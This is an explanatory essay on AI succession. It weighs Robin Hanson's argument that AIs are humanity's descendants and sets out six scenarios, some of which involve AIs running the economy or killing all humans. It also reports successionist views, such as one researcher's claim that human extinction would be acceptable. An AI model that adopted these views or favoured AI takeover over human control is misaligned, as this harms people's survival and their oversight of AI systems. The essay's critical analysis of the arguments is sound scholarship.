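# AI succession: continuation of humanity or its replacement?

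## The question, the scenarios and the basic ideas

AI succession is a future in which AI systems, rather than biological humans, hold most of the power and do most of the thinking on Earth. Our successors are whatever beings hold that position after us. People disagree about whether to describe such a handover as the continuation of humanity or its replacement. Some regard the AI systems as humanity's descendants. Others regard them as invaders that push humanity aside, or kill it, and take its place. The description matters because most people wish their descendants well and would fight an invader. Successionism is the view that succession by AI would be good, or at least that humans should not resist it.

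The best-known quarrel on the subject took place in July 2015, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed it in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article for which reporters spoke to two of the guests. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argued about AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

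Musk gave a harsher version under oath in 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk also told the jury that OpenAI exists because of the insult, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The jury rejected his suit in May, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case concerned OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't show whether Musk's account of Page's words is accurate.

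Even the date is uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Neither the Times article nor the court reports include Page's own account, so it is safer to treat the exchange as a story about Page than as a statement of his views. The two versions also describe different futures, with humans merging with machines in the Times version and every human dead in Musk's sworn version. Many people who could accept merging would be appalled by extinction, but the insult is the same in both versions.

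### From Butler to the "Worthy Successor"

The idea goes back to the first years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever, much as animals had developed from simpler creatures. He found a vestigial organ in the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept the heat off the table. In his scheme, usefulness to man replaced natural selection, since people keep and improve the machines that serve them and the others die out.

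Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that humans would one day stand to machines as the horse and the dog stand to humans. He thought life under the machines might be quite comfortable, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and so would have reason to be kind. Then, in his last paragraph, he called for the immediate destruction of every machine on Earth. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. He later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

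The family metaphor gets its usual name, "mind children", from the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) looked forward to machines as complex as ourselves and eventually far beyond us. He wrote that in that world the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which describes both replacement and continuation. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) told his audience that, depending on their point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

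Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered yes to the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), and added that the robots "will be our children". He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and his account of how people become machines helps explain why. Moravec's robots begin as factory and household appliances and become more intelligent each decade. In Minsky's account, people replace their worn-out organs, then add to their brains, then replace their brains too. They gradually turn themselves into machines, with no day on which one group hands over to another.

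Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, turned the metaphor into an argument. He wrote *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* for Quillette soon after a public petition for a six-month moratorium on some AI research, and aimed it at people who compare future AIs to an alien invasion. He says AIs are literally our descendants because we fill them with human culture and they will pass it on. He compares opposing them to forbidding anyone from leaving Earth because space people would eventually outnumber Earth people and might attack them. Hanson thinks this reasoning is plainly mistaken. Before any space people exist, they are just some of the descendants we could have, and he argues that evolution gives us no general reason to take sides against them.

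By 2025 successionism had its own social scene. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around the idea of an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Other guests wanted to merge with AI or to keep some improved version of humanity going, so even sympathisers disagreed about whether humanity should end or change.

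### The argument in four sentences

The main argument for the "continuation" side, associated above all with Hanson, is that human values would change greatly over the coming millennia even without advanced AI. On this view, AI systems that learn from human culture inherit a great deal from us, so they are humanity's descendants in much the way that later biological people are. Both kinds of descendant will have to compete, and competition rewards similar behaviour in both. So by handing the future to AI systems, we would lose less, compared with what would have happened anyway, than people suppose when they call it replacement.

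AI systems might not share our values, but the argument is that our biological descendants might not either. It also holds that people tend to compare an AI future with the present when they should compare it with the other possible futures. To judge this argument, readers need some idea of how selection works outside biology and why two beings that behave alike can still want different things.

### Selection, culture and values

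Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation). Their offspring or copies must resemble them more than they resemble the rest of the population (inheritance). Some of the differences must affect how many offspring or copies each member leaves (differential reproduction). Where all three hold, the traits that lead to more copies become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

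A trait that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage can spread through a population, given enough time. Suppose 1% of a population carries the trait, and carriers leave 10% more copies per generation than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows 10% each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 48 generations, or about 1,200 years for humans at 25 years a generation. Minsky imagined a machine that could copy itself in a week. At that pace, the same change would take less than a year.

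None of the three conditions requires DNA. Moravec applied them to machine minds living in the solar system, which he expected to redesign themselves constantly while keeping a core "constitution" of basic principles. Occasionally a constitution changes slightly, or one mind adopts part of another's. Minds with more effective constitutions multiply and some of the others go extinct, so the constitutions evolve even though each mind plans its own redesign carefully.

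The conditions can also fail. A population of identical AI systems has no variation to select from. If engineers carried nothing over from one system to the next, there would be no inheritance. And if some authority fixed the number of copies of every system regardless of how it behaved, traits would not affect reproduction. Whether selection would act on AI systems, and in which direction, therefore depends partly on how people build and copy them.

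A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some heritable traits spread faster than others. Biologists call the favoured traits adaptive, meaning only that a trait makes its lineage more common in that environment, though it may also be cruel or stupid.

Cultural evolution is the same process at work on things people learn from each other, such as techniques, beliefs, manners and laws. People do these things differently, they copy one another, and some versions get copied more. Unlike genes, cultural traits can come from teachers, strangers and books as well as from parents, and a person can pass on something learned only last year. A cultural trait can spread even if its carriers have no children. Monastic celibacy, for example, lasted for many centuries because monasteries recruited other people's sons. Culture can also change much faster than genes, and Moravec thought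 that printing and later inventions had sped it up further.

Hanson writes in the Quillette essay that for at least the last ten thousand years, most of what codes for human behaviour has been in culture, not DNA. This is a strong claim, and he gives no measurement for it. If culture carries most of what makes people behave as they do, then an AI trained on human culture inherits most of it. But if DNA still supplies the deeper part, such as what we find painful or whom we love, then the AI inherits our culture without that part of us.

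A being's values are the things it aims at for their own sake, while its behaviour includes many things it does only as a means to something else. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would still study physics, because physics would help it build better paperclip machinery. It might run the same experiment as a human physicist who wants to know the answer, and get the same result, but it would do so only to make more paperclips.

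Moravec expected his space-faring minds to be trustworthy because they would live and remember more or less forever, and nobody would trade with a known cheat. A mind might keep its promises to protect its reputation or because it cares about the others. An observer could not tell which until cheating became advantageous, and that could take a very long time.

### Six scenarios

"Continuation" and "replacement" each cover several questions: whether the successors descend from us, how much their values differ from ours, how fast the change comes, and whether anyone is killed. The following six scenarios separate these questions.

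1. Nobody builds advanced AI. Human culture and human genes go on changing for thousands of years.
2. Brain emulations come to outnumber biological people. An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would.
3. AIs trained on human culture run the economy, and humans live on as a secure minority.
4. AIs trained on human culture run the economy, as in scenario 3, but humans have ever fewer children and die out. Nobody kills anyone.
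5. AIs with recognisably human values kill the humans.
6. AIs with aims alien to us kill the humans.

Earlier writers described versions of most of these scenarios. Minsky thought copying a brain was feasible in principle because a copy would only need to reproduce enough of what each part does, not every detail. Scenario 3 resembles the long retirement that Moravec foresaw, with humans living on taxes from robot companies, though his humans also keep the vote and deny it to the robots. In Butler's less flattering version, humans are kept like well-treated domestic animals. Alexander's optimistic story includes something like scenario 4, in which humans may die out because robots are more fun to be with than other people. Scenario 6 is the paperclip maximizer. It is also close to what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears. Hanson quotes him as expecting that "literally everyone on Earth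 will die" if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions.

The scenarios are most useful when compared. Scenarios 3 and 4 can have the same AIs with the same values and differ only in whether humans still exist. Humans are gone in both 4 and 5, but they are killed only in 5. They are also killed in 6, but the successors there have different values from those in 5. A person who finds 6 much worse than 5 must care about what the successors want, beyond what they did to us.

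Scenario 1 provides a baseline and raises the question of speed. In it, values change a great deal over hundreds of generations without AI. If the people at the end are as foreign to us as the AIs of scenario 3, someone who is untroubled by scenario 1 but dreads scenario 3 may be objecting to the pace of change. However, pace is hard to define because calendar time and lived time can differ. Minsky suggested that artificial minds might think a million times faster than we do, and an emulation running at that speed would live through a thousand years of experience in less than nine hours.

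Descent is the hardest of these matters to isolate. An emulation in scenario 2 carries over one person's mind, while the AIs of scenario 3 have learned from the writing of millions of people, and neither has a human parent in the ordinary sense. The AIs of scenario 6 might have learned from the same writing and still have alien aims, so descent and shared values need not go together. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten offers a useful comparison. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth, crewed by conscious individuals with hopes and dreams like ours, and he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. This is nearly scenario 5 without the descent from humans. Anyone who would fight the aliens but let the AIs of scenario 5 have their way because they are our children is treating the two cases differently only because of descent.

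## What makes a later being a descendant

In his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word literally when he calls AIs our descendants. He uses it as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, and regards the usual meaning of children, grandchildren and so on as a special case. He is answering critics who think he is stretching a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA and do not belong to our species.

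### Hanson's definition

Selection in this general sense favours "a tendency of things to cause similar future things with a similar tendency". A descendant is one of these similar future things. It must be partly caused by the earlier thing, resemble it, and tend to cause more things of the same sort. A footprint resembles the foot that made it but doesn't make more footprints, so it has a weak claim to be the foot's descendant.

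The definition does not mention birth, so it has some odd results. Hanson counts a thing's own later self as a descendant, because it is a similar future thing. He also counts living people whose behaviour we change to be more like ours. If a girl teaches her grandfather chess and he goes on to teach other people, he is her descendant in this one respect.

Hanson accepts odder cases than that and ranks them, placing advanced AIs well above them all. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants. But they share almost nothing with you, and friction soon stops them, so he likens them to infertile mules. An avalanche and the cascade in a nuclear bomb go on for longer, but both end quickly. A self-copying computer virus will probably die out too, though it has a better chance if it can also alter its copies. A novel resembles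 its author in some ways, and if other writers imitate it, those writers and their novels are all descendants of the first author, but novels still need people to reproduce.

Natural selection comes in degrees, according to *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Computer viruses are a marginal case because the most infectious ones survive, but a person designed them and many never mutate. Empires are another, since successful ones conquer their neighbours but don't produce small new empires. If selection comes in degrees, descent probably does too, and asking how much passes from us to AIs is more useful than asking whether they are our descendants.

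Hanson has an answer to this, because he does not think all descendants deserve the same treatment. The ones most worth indulging, he says, have four marks:

- they inherit more features from us;
- they most need our support;
- they do the least harm to our other descendants;
- they seem more likely to reproduce and spread widely in a broad range of circumstances.

Hanson expects advanced AIs to do well by this standard, because they are already taking in nearly all of our culture that they can. How much culture that is remains an empirical question. The other marks give mixed results. AIs that kill the humans, as in scenarios 5 and 6, do the greatest possible harm to our other descendants. In scenario 3 the AIs run the economy, so they hardly need our support, although their early ancestors did. Hanson does not explain how to weigh one mark against another, so the list can't settle a case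 where an AI inherits a lot and also does a lot of harm.

### The argument about rivals and descendants

The argument in the Quillette essay depends on this broad notion of descent. It goes as follows.

1. Evolution gives creatures two habits. They are wary of rivals, meaning creatures alive at the same time that compete with them for mates, allies or resources, and the stranger the rivals, the warier they are. They are indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones.
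2. Human-level AIs do not exist yet, so they are not our rivals today.
3. When they do exist, they will have inherited much of our culture, which now holds most of what codes for human behaviour. That makes them our descendants.
4. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, including descendants very unlike themselves.
5. So people who want to fight future AIs because of their strangeness are making a "huge evolutionary mistake".

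Hanson also gives practical advice, ending his piece on descendants in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024) with the words "Let us indulge them". For that advice to follow, we must also have reason to avoid evolutionary mistakes, a premise he leaves unstated.

Hanson supports the claim about timing with a comparison to a ban on leaving Earth. He grants that once some people live on Earth and others in space, each group might sensibly take its own side. But someone who forbids space travel now, to protect future people on Earth, is favouring some great-grandchildren over others. Hanson says AIs are descendants who spread into "mind space", the range of possible minds, much as settlers spread into physical space.

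Hanson allows one exception, that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, this exception could cover nearly everyone, because any family might have a great-grandchild in orbit but nobody's biological great-grandchild will be an AI. Hanson can avoid this result only by counting cultural descendants as fully ours. His analogy between AI and space settlement therefore assumes what he needs to show, and someone who doubts that AIs are descendants has no reason to find it convincing.

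### Descendants can be rivals

A being can be both a descendant and a rival, because descent is about its origin and rivalry is about its current relationship to others. A prince who deposes his father is both his heir and his rival. Hanson's broad definition of "descendant" increases the overlap because it includes living people who have copied us. An apprentice who learns a baker's recipes and opens a shop across the street is the baker's cultural descendant and also his competitor.

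Hanson doesn't deny that AIs could become rivals later, but he says they are not rivals now and that it makes little sense to act today on a future rivalry. But people often do act early on conflicts they can foresee. For example, a breeder can decline to mate two vicious dogs without being hostile to the puppies they might have had. Also, even if human-level AIs are decades away, as Hanson expected in 2023, many of the people who will have to live with them are already alive, some of them in primary school. Their parents are therefore choosing between descendants who already exist and ones who are only possible.

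*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a forum post, reprints an early version of Hanson's view. He told two AI-risk researchers, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that their worry was the old conflict between generations, made worse by faster change in values and abilities. He compared strict control over the values of AIs to brainwashing children. The person who reposted the comment replies that somebody has to decide which AIs to build. If one method would produce AIs friendly to humans and another would produce unfriendly ones, choosing either method prevents the AIs that the other would have produced. If preventing a possible AI wrongs it, both choices do wrong, and that wrong gives no reason to prefer either method.

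Another objection in the same reply is that you can call the design of a nuclear weapon, or a computer virus, our "child", but you wouldn't then treat it as you treat your children. Anyone who wants us to treat AIs like children has to show that they resemble children in the ways that matter. A commenter on the post suggests one possible difference. Human children have always differed from their parents in values, but they don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. If indulgence towards children evolved under those conditions, it may be a poor guide to treating descendants who could kill everyone.

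Transmissible cancers are a harder case. Most tumours die with their host, but a few kinds spread between animals, including a venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and several cancers of clams and other bivalves. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that these lineages began as ordinary body cells that escaped their host's controls. The cells passed between animals, accumulated mutations and underwent natural selection over many generations. They now form evolving populations of their own that live as parasites on their hosts.

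The dog tumour descends from a dog by an unbroken chain of cell divisions, and it inherited that dog's DNA. Biologically, it has a better claim to descent than any AI trained on text will have, yet nobody concludes that dogs or their vets should tolerate it. Hanson could reply that the tumour harms other dogs and has inherited none of their behaviour, so it has too few marks of a worthy descendant. This seems right. But if harm and inherited behaviour decide the question for the tumour, they should also decide it for AIs, and descent itself adds very little.

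### A third outcome: the parts combine

Rainey is mainly interested in how a lineage that arises inside an organism can instead become part of a new individual. An evolutionary individual is a unit that selection acts on as a whole, such as a deer but not one of its liver cells. Rainey uses the term "autogenic transition" for a change in which something a lineage has produced from within becomes a regular part of how parents produce offspring. The combination must then vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit. He cites experiments with microbes in which mutant cells that had exploited simple groups of cells came, under the right conditions, to seed new groups.

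Tools and language have shaped human evolution without meeting this condition, and today's AI systems don't meet it either. Developers retrain and update large language models, so improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce independently. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent", while Hanson would call it descent because he counts a thing's later versions among its descendants. Much of the dispute over whether AIs descend from anything is about how to define descent.

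AI could meet Rainey's condition in two ways. AI systems might reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then become so interdependent with humans that the two succeed or fail together. Or each child might receive an AI derived from the ones its parents used, so that every family would pass down an AI line alongside its human one. Rainey also imagines businesses whose routines and training methods are stored in AI systems. People could copy those systems to found daughter companies, which would recruit staff who comply with the systems' decisions.

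The result would be a merger, in which AI is neither humanity's descendant nor an outsider that replaces it, and the terms might be bad for humans. The complex cells that make up our bodies began when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genome and works under the control of the nucleus. Rainey thinks humans could end up in the position of the mitochondrion, and that AI's origin within our own lineage "would confer no protection". He presents this as speculation about AI, but the general point that a shared origin gives no protection is better supported, because selection acts on what the parts of a combination do, regardless of where they came from.

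### Genes, culture and the question of which lineage

Hanson treats inheritance through culture as equal to inheritance through DNA by using "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and that of our descendants. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that this confuses the several lines of inheritance a human being carries, each with its own generations. Machines will inherit our memes, the units of culture that spread by copying, but not our DNA. The paper argues that when people protest that machines may put an end to their families, one lineage is competing with another, and that this is not an evolutionary mistake.

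Adoption shows why it matters whether we mean genetic or cultural lineage. Suppose a gene makes people adopt children at random from the whole population instead of having their own. The gene will not spread, because most of the adopted children lack it. But if the parents teach the children to adopt too, the custom can last for generations, as monastic celibacy did. Natural selection may favour the custom even though it works against the gene, so a person who carries both can't use it to decide which one to side with.

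The critic also argues, less convincingly, that by Hanson's definition the bacteria we excrete from our guts would count as our descendants. Hanson could put these bacteria near the pebbles, since they inherit almost nothing of what people do. Readers of Hanson's post on descendants also complain that evolutionary biologists use "descendant" only for biological offspring. They may be right about usage, but Hanson could choose another word for the AIs, and the competition between lineages would remain.

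Hanson gives a useful test in *On Evolved Values*. A person whose actions make the colour purple more common in the world is not necessarily succeeding in evolutionary terms. Purple spreads because the person has a package of traits that leads them to promote it. If purple does nothing to help that package reproduce, the package may shrink, and purple will then decline too.

In scenario 4, the AIs keep human music, law and jokes while the humans die out, and the music might turn out to be like the purple. It may differ in that purple needs people to promote it, while AIs might pass music on to the AIs they build. Whether they would depends on why they make music. AIs that compose because human customers pay for it would have no reason to continue once the customers had gone. Hanson's argument needs the inherited parts of our culture to keep reproducing without the rest of the human package,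 and this isn't guaranteed just because AIs have learned them.

### From what selection favours to what we should care about

Even if Hanson is right on all these points and AIs are our descendants in the fullest sense, it doesn't follow that we have reason to care for them. Creatures that care for their descendants are common because natural selection favours them, but that doesn't show that descendants are worth caring for.

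Around 250 million years ago, the ancestors of mammals included cynodonts, some of them small animals that lived in burrows. Any care they gave went to their immediate young. A line continues if each generation looks after the next, so no cynodont had to care about remote descendants. Suppose a cynodont that wants insects and a warm burrow could foresee whales, bats and humans. If a lineage of unrelated reptiles would leave the world with more insects and warm burrows, that future would suit the cynodont better than ours. We are glad that cynodonts gave rise to mammals, but any other successors would have been just as glad of whatever produced them.

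Human love, similarly, no longer always serves reproductive success. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that you probably wouldn't stop loving your children if they gave up their genomes, and that evolution can't want anything. The first point helps Hanson, since it shows that people can love someone without sharing genes with them. But the second means that people who refuse to love an AI aren't failing evolution.

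Hanson concedes part of this in *On Evolved Values*, where he writes that you might not care much about winning the evolutionary game and might be content to pursue the values you have now. He says tendencies like yours will then become a shrinking share of future behaviour. Whether this prediction should worry you depends on what you want. People who hope that kindness will be common in a thousand years have a reason to promote it among AIs as well as humans, but no reason to promote AIs that inherit our engineering and none of our kindness, however directly they descend from us.

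Hanson's argument can also be made without relying on evolution, as an appeal to consistency. Most people accept that their great-grandchildren will be strange to them and wish them well anyway, so they should extend the same goodwill to strange AIs. This is probably the best version of his case, because it starts from something people already feel. Whether it succeeds depends on why they feel that goodwill. One of Hanson's readers suggests that people rarely value descendants simply as descendants, and instead are attached to particular people they know and to humanity for the traits that humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience. An AI might have some of those traits. If it can suffer, that alone is a reason not to mistreat it, and the reason would be just as strong if the AI had come from another planet.

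Hanson's definition covers the successors in all six scenarios, including the AIs of scenario 6 if they learned from human writing and go on to build others like themselves. So people who compare such AIs to an alien fleet are wrong about where the AIs come from, because humans will have made them and passed something on to them. Those people may still be right about how the AIs will behave, since a machine can inherit our languages, mathematics and knowledge of chemistry without caring about anything we care about.

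## What it would take for humanity to continue

Someone who says that humanity will continue through AI can be right about descent and wrong about everything else that listeners hope for. "Humanity continues" has at least five meanings:

- Living people survive. The people alive when a change begins live through it.
- The species survives. There are still members of *Homo sapiens*, meaning organisms that could have children with people of today.
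- The lineage survives. There are still beings that descend from us and go on to reproduce.
- The culture or values survive. Much of what people now do and care about for its own sake goes on, whoever does it.
- Each stage endorses the next. Whoever holds power at one time approves of those who take over.

Any one of these can be true while the other four are false. Suppose an AI scans everyone's brain by force, destroys the bodies and runs the copies forever. The copies can't reproduce, and the AI edits their tastes until none of those tastes are human, but they keep their memories. If a person can survive a scan, then living people have survived, but nothing else has.

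Suppose everyone dies, and ten thousand years later visitors from another star rebuild some humans from a DNA sequence on a disk. The species is back, but no human gave birth to these people or taught them anything. If the visitors ignored the DNA and took up our music and law instead, only our culture would survive (although Hanson's loosest use of "descendant" would include the visitors too). Only our lineage would survive if our descendants evolved over millions of years, against their own wishes, into burrowing animals without language.

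Humanity could also approve of each stage of a change that ends in its extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) imagines an AI far more capable than any human that persuades everyone that birth always harms the child. People freely stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years.

### Two ways for a species to end

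A species can vanish without anything unusual happening to its members. Suppose a population of lizards evolves longer legs and a different skull over two million years, until biologists comparing the first skeletons with the last assign them to different species. The old species no longer exists, but its lineage never died out. Biologists call this pseudoextinction.

Now suppose that a few lizards drift to an island and become a new species there, while a disease kills all the lizards on the mainland. Again the old species is gone and a species descended from it lives on. But this time there was a last mainland lizard, and it left no descendants.

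Minsky's gradual conversion of people into machines would be close to pseudoextinction, since the whole population turns into something else. Moravec's robots are a separate branch, and the people who built them may or may not survive alongside them. Today's AI systems exist beside their makers, like the island lizards, although comparing AI succession to human evolution suggests pseudoextinction. In scenario 4, the mainland population later dies out.

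Torres has a name for the human version of pseudoextinction, "phyletic extinction", which in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* means that *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an article for Salon, describes three other kinds:

- terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever;
- final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors;
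- normative extinction, in which it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

(The Daily Nous discussion uses "terminal" more narrowly, to mean that we also leave no successors.) If a paperclip maximizer kills everyone, the extinction is terminal but not final, because the AI comes after us. It is also normative, since a successor that only makes paperclips lacks nearly everything we would want a successor to have. Scenario 4 is terminal too, but people will disagree about whether it is normative. Calling an extinction normative requires a judgement about what successors ought to be like, whereas calling it terminal only requires knowing that no humans are alive.

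In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) also separates the process of dying out ("Going Extinct") from the state of no longer existing ("Being Extinct"). Scenarios 4 and 5 differ in the process but end in the same state. Whether that state is bad apart from the process depends on whether humanity's survival has value in itself.

### Bostrom's definition

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk without mentioning our species. His definition, as restated in *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), covers any risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 paper quoted in Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, Bostrom explained that the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value. He wrote that if we changed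 ourselves so much that we could no longer interbreed with people of today, the result might be very desirable.

The AIs of scenarios 4, 5 and 6 are all intelligent and all come from Earth, so none of these scenarios annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life. Under Bostrom's definition, whether they are existential catastrophes then depends on what happens to that life's potential. A paperclip maximizer wastes it, so Bostrom can call scenario 6 an existential catastrophe. But if the AIs of scenario 5 kill eight billion people and go on to build a splendid civilisation, no existential catastrophe has occurred under his definition. He need not approve of these AIs, since mass murder is wrong whether or not it is an existential catastrophe.

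Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also use "human" in a wide sense, applying it to any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that, under this definition, an AI descendant of this kind could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction", and compares the result to genocide.

Two people can therefore both oppose human extinction and want opposite things. Torres suspects that many notable signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" had the wide meaning in mind. The evidence is mostly passages from Bostrom and other philosophers, and Torres grants that not every signatory shares these philosophers' outlook, so we can infer little from it about any particular signatory.

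Lavazza and Vilaça propose something close to preserving human values without the species. If climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe out humanity, they would build humanoid robots that imitate our main characteristics and pass on what is valuable in us. The robots should at least be conscious or rational. Lavazza and Vilaça even suggest that a superintelligent AI that replaced everyone would be a kind of "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. However, their plan is for an emergency. Someone who wants heirs because death is near need not think that having heirs is as good as living, and has no reason to die sooner for the heirs' sake.

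### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit's work on individual people offers one way to argue that if AIs could carry on everything valuable about us, it should not matter that they are not the same species. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in a person's survival, and that being the same person does not matter in itself.

He defined this continuity in terms of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these connections as ordinarily hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An old woman may remember nothing of being five, but such a chain still connects her to the child she was.

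Parfit's branching case concerns a man whose two identical brothers have working bodies but no working brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half in each body. Two people wake up, each with his memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and there is no reason to pick either one. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived, and the success of the other half takes nothing away from him. He therefore keeps what he wanted from survival, even though neither person is him.

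In Parfit's spectrum case, surgeons replace some of a man's cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. If they replace only a few, he wakes up as himself, but if they replace all of them, he is dead and a copy of Garbo wakes up. A single cell seems unlikely to make the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle of the range, because once we know how many cells and memories carry over, there is no further fact to find.

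The spectrum is a good model of pseudoextinction. No lizard was the first of the new species, and exactly when the old species ended is also an empty question. Parfit compared persons to clubs and nations, whose continued existence consists in facts about their members and what they do together.

AI succession looks more like another of Parfit's cases, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. The scan damages the traveller's heart, so he will die within days, but he can talk to his replica in the meantime. Parfit thought dying in this way was about as good as ordinary survival. The last humans in scenario 4 are in roughly the traveller's position, with the AIs in place of the replica.

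But the replica remembers the traveller's whole life, while an AI trained on the writing of millions of people doesn't remember being any of them. An emulation comes much closer. Human generations don't remember being one another either, and are connected mostly by teaching. Finneron-Burns describes a case by the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from nothing, without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If he is right, passing on culture is the closest humanity comes to psychological continuity. That favours Hanson, because AIs receive a great deal of human culture.

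The analogy is weakest when applied to killing. The traveller's replica will love the traveller's children and finish his book. A woman whom the AIs kill in scenario 5 has no replica, and sharing humanity's taste in music doesn't make the AIs a continuation of her. Her survival depended on the continuity of her own mind, and continuity between humanity in general and the AIs can't replace that.

Branching is also less puzzling for a species than for a person, because one person can't be two but lineages branch all the time. Parfit's branching argument works because the man loses his identity and nothing else of importance. When AIs branch off and the humans die out, as in scenario 4, human bodies, families and childhoods disappear as well, so someone can agree with Parfit about the man and still mourn these losses.

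### Could an AI be one of us?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (Philosophy of AI), Sauchelli asks who "we" are when people say that AI may kill us all. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. Supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self, which could in principle be separated from its organism.

If we are essentially *Homo sapiens*, then we go extinct when our descendants become a new species, however much they resemble us. Many people who worry about extinction would reject this. Sauchelli therefore considers a wider property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other organisms properly related to it. An animalist who adopts H can count biological successors as some of us, but not non-biological AIs. If such AIs took over and nothing with H survived, we would be extinct, however benevolent the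 AIs were.

Suddenly worsening environmental conditions might,  in a hypothetical case, leave people able to stay alive only by replacing everything except their upper brains with machinery. On this wider animalism, that would be extinction, even if they might later return to flesh, because so little of the original organism would remain. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and that the psychological approach suits them better.

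Under the psychological approach, whether AIs could be some of us depends on what consciousness requires. If it requires living nervous tissue, AIs that run on chips are excluded again. If it requires only the right functional organisation, conscious AIs might count as some of us, and we would not necessarily be extinct if only they survived. The approach also implies new ways to die out. If our identity depends on memory, an event that erased everyone's memory would end us even if every body lived. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness, and so doubts that today's AI systems could be some of us.

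Even if AIs can be conscious, that isn't enough to make them count as "us". A theory of what kind of thing we are can rule some AIs out, but it doesn't settle which things of that kind belong to "us". If we are minds, intelligent aliens are minds too, and nobody would say that humanity had survived because some aliens had. To count as one of us, an AI also needs some link to us, such as memory, descent or upbringing.

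Finneron-Burns starts from what people value about humanity. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives in both, but she thinks humanity has ended. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view humanity would also end if uploads or AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

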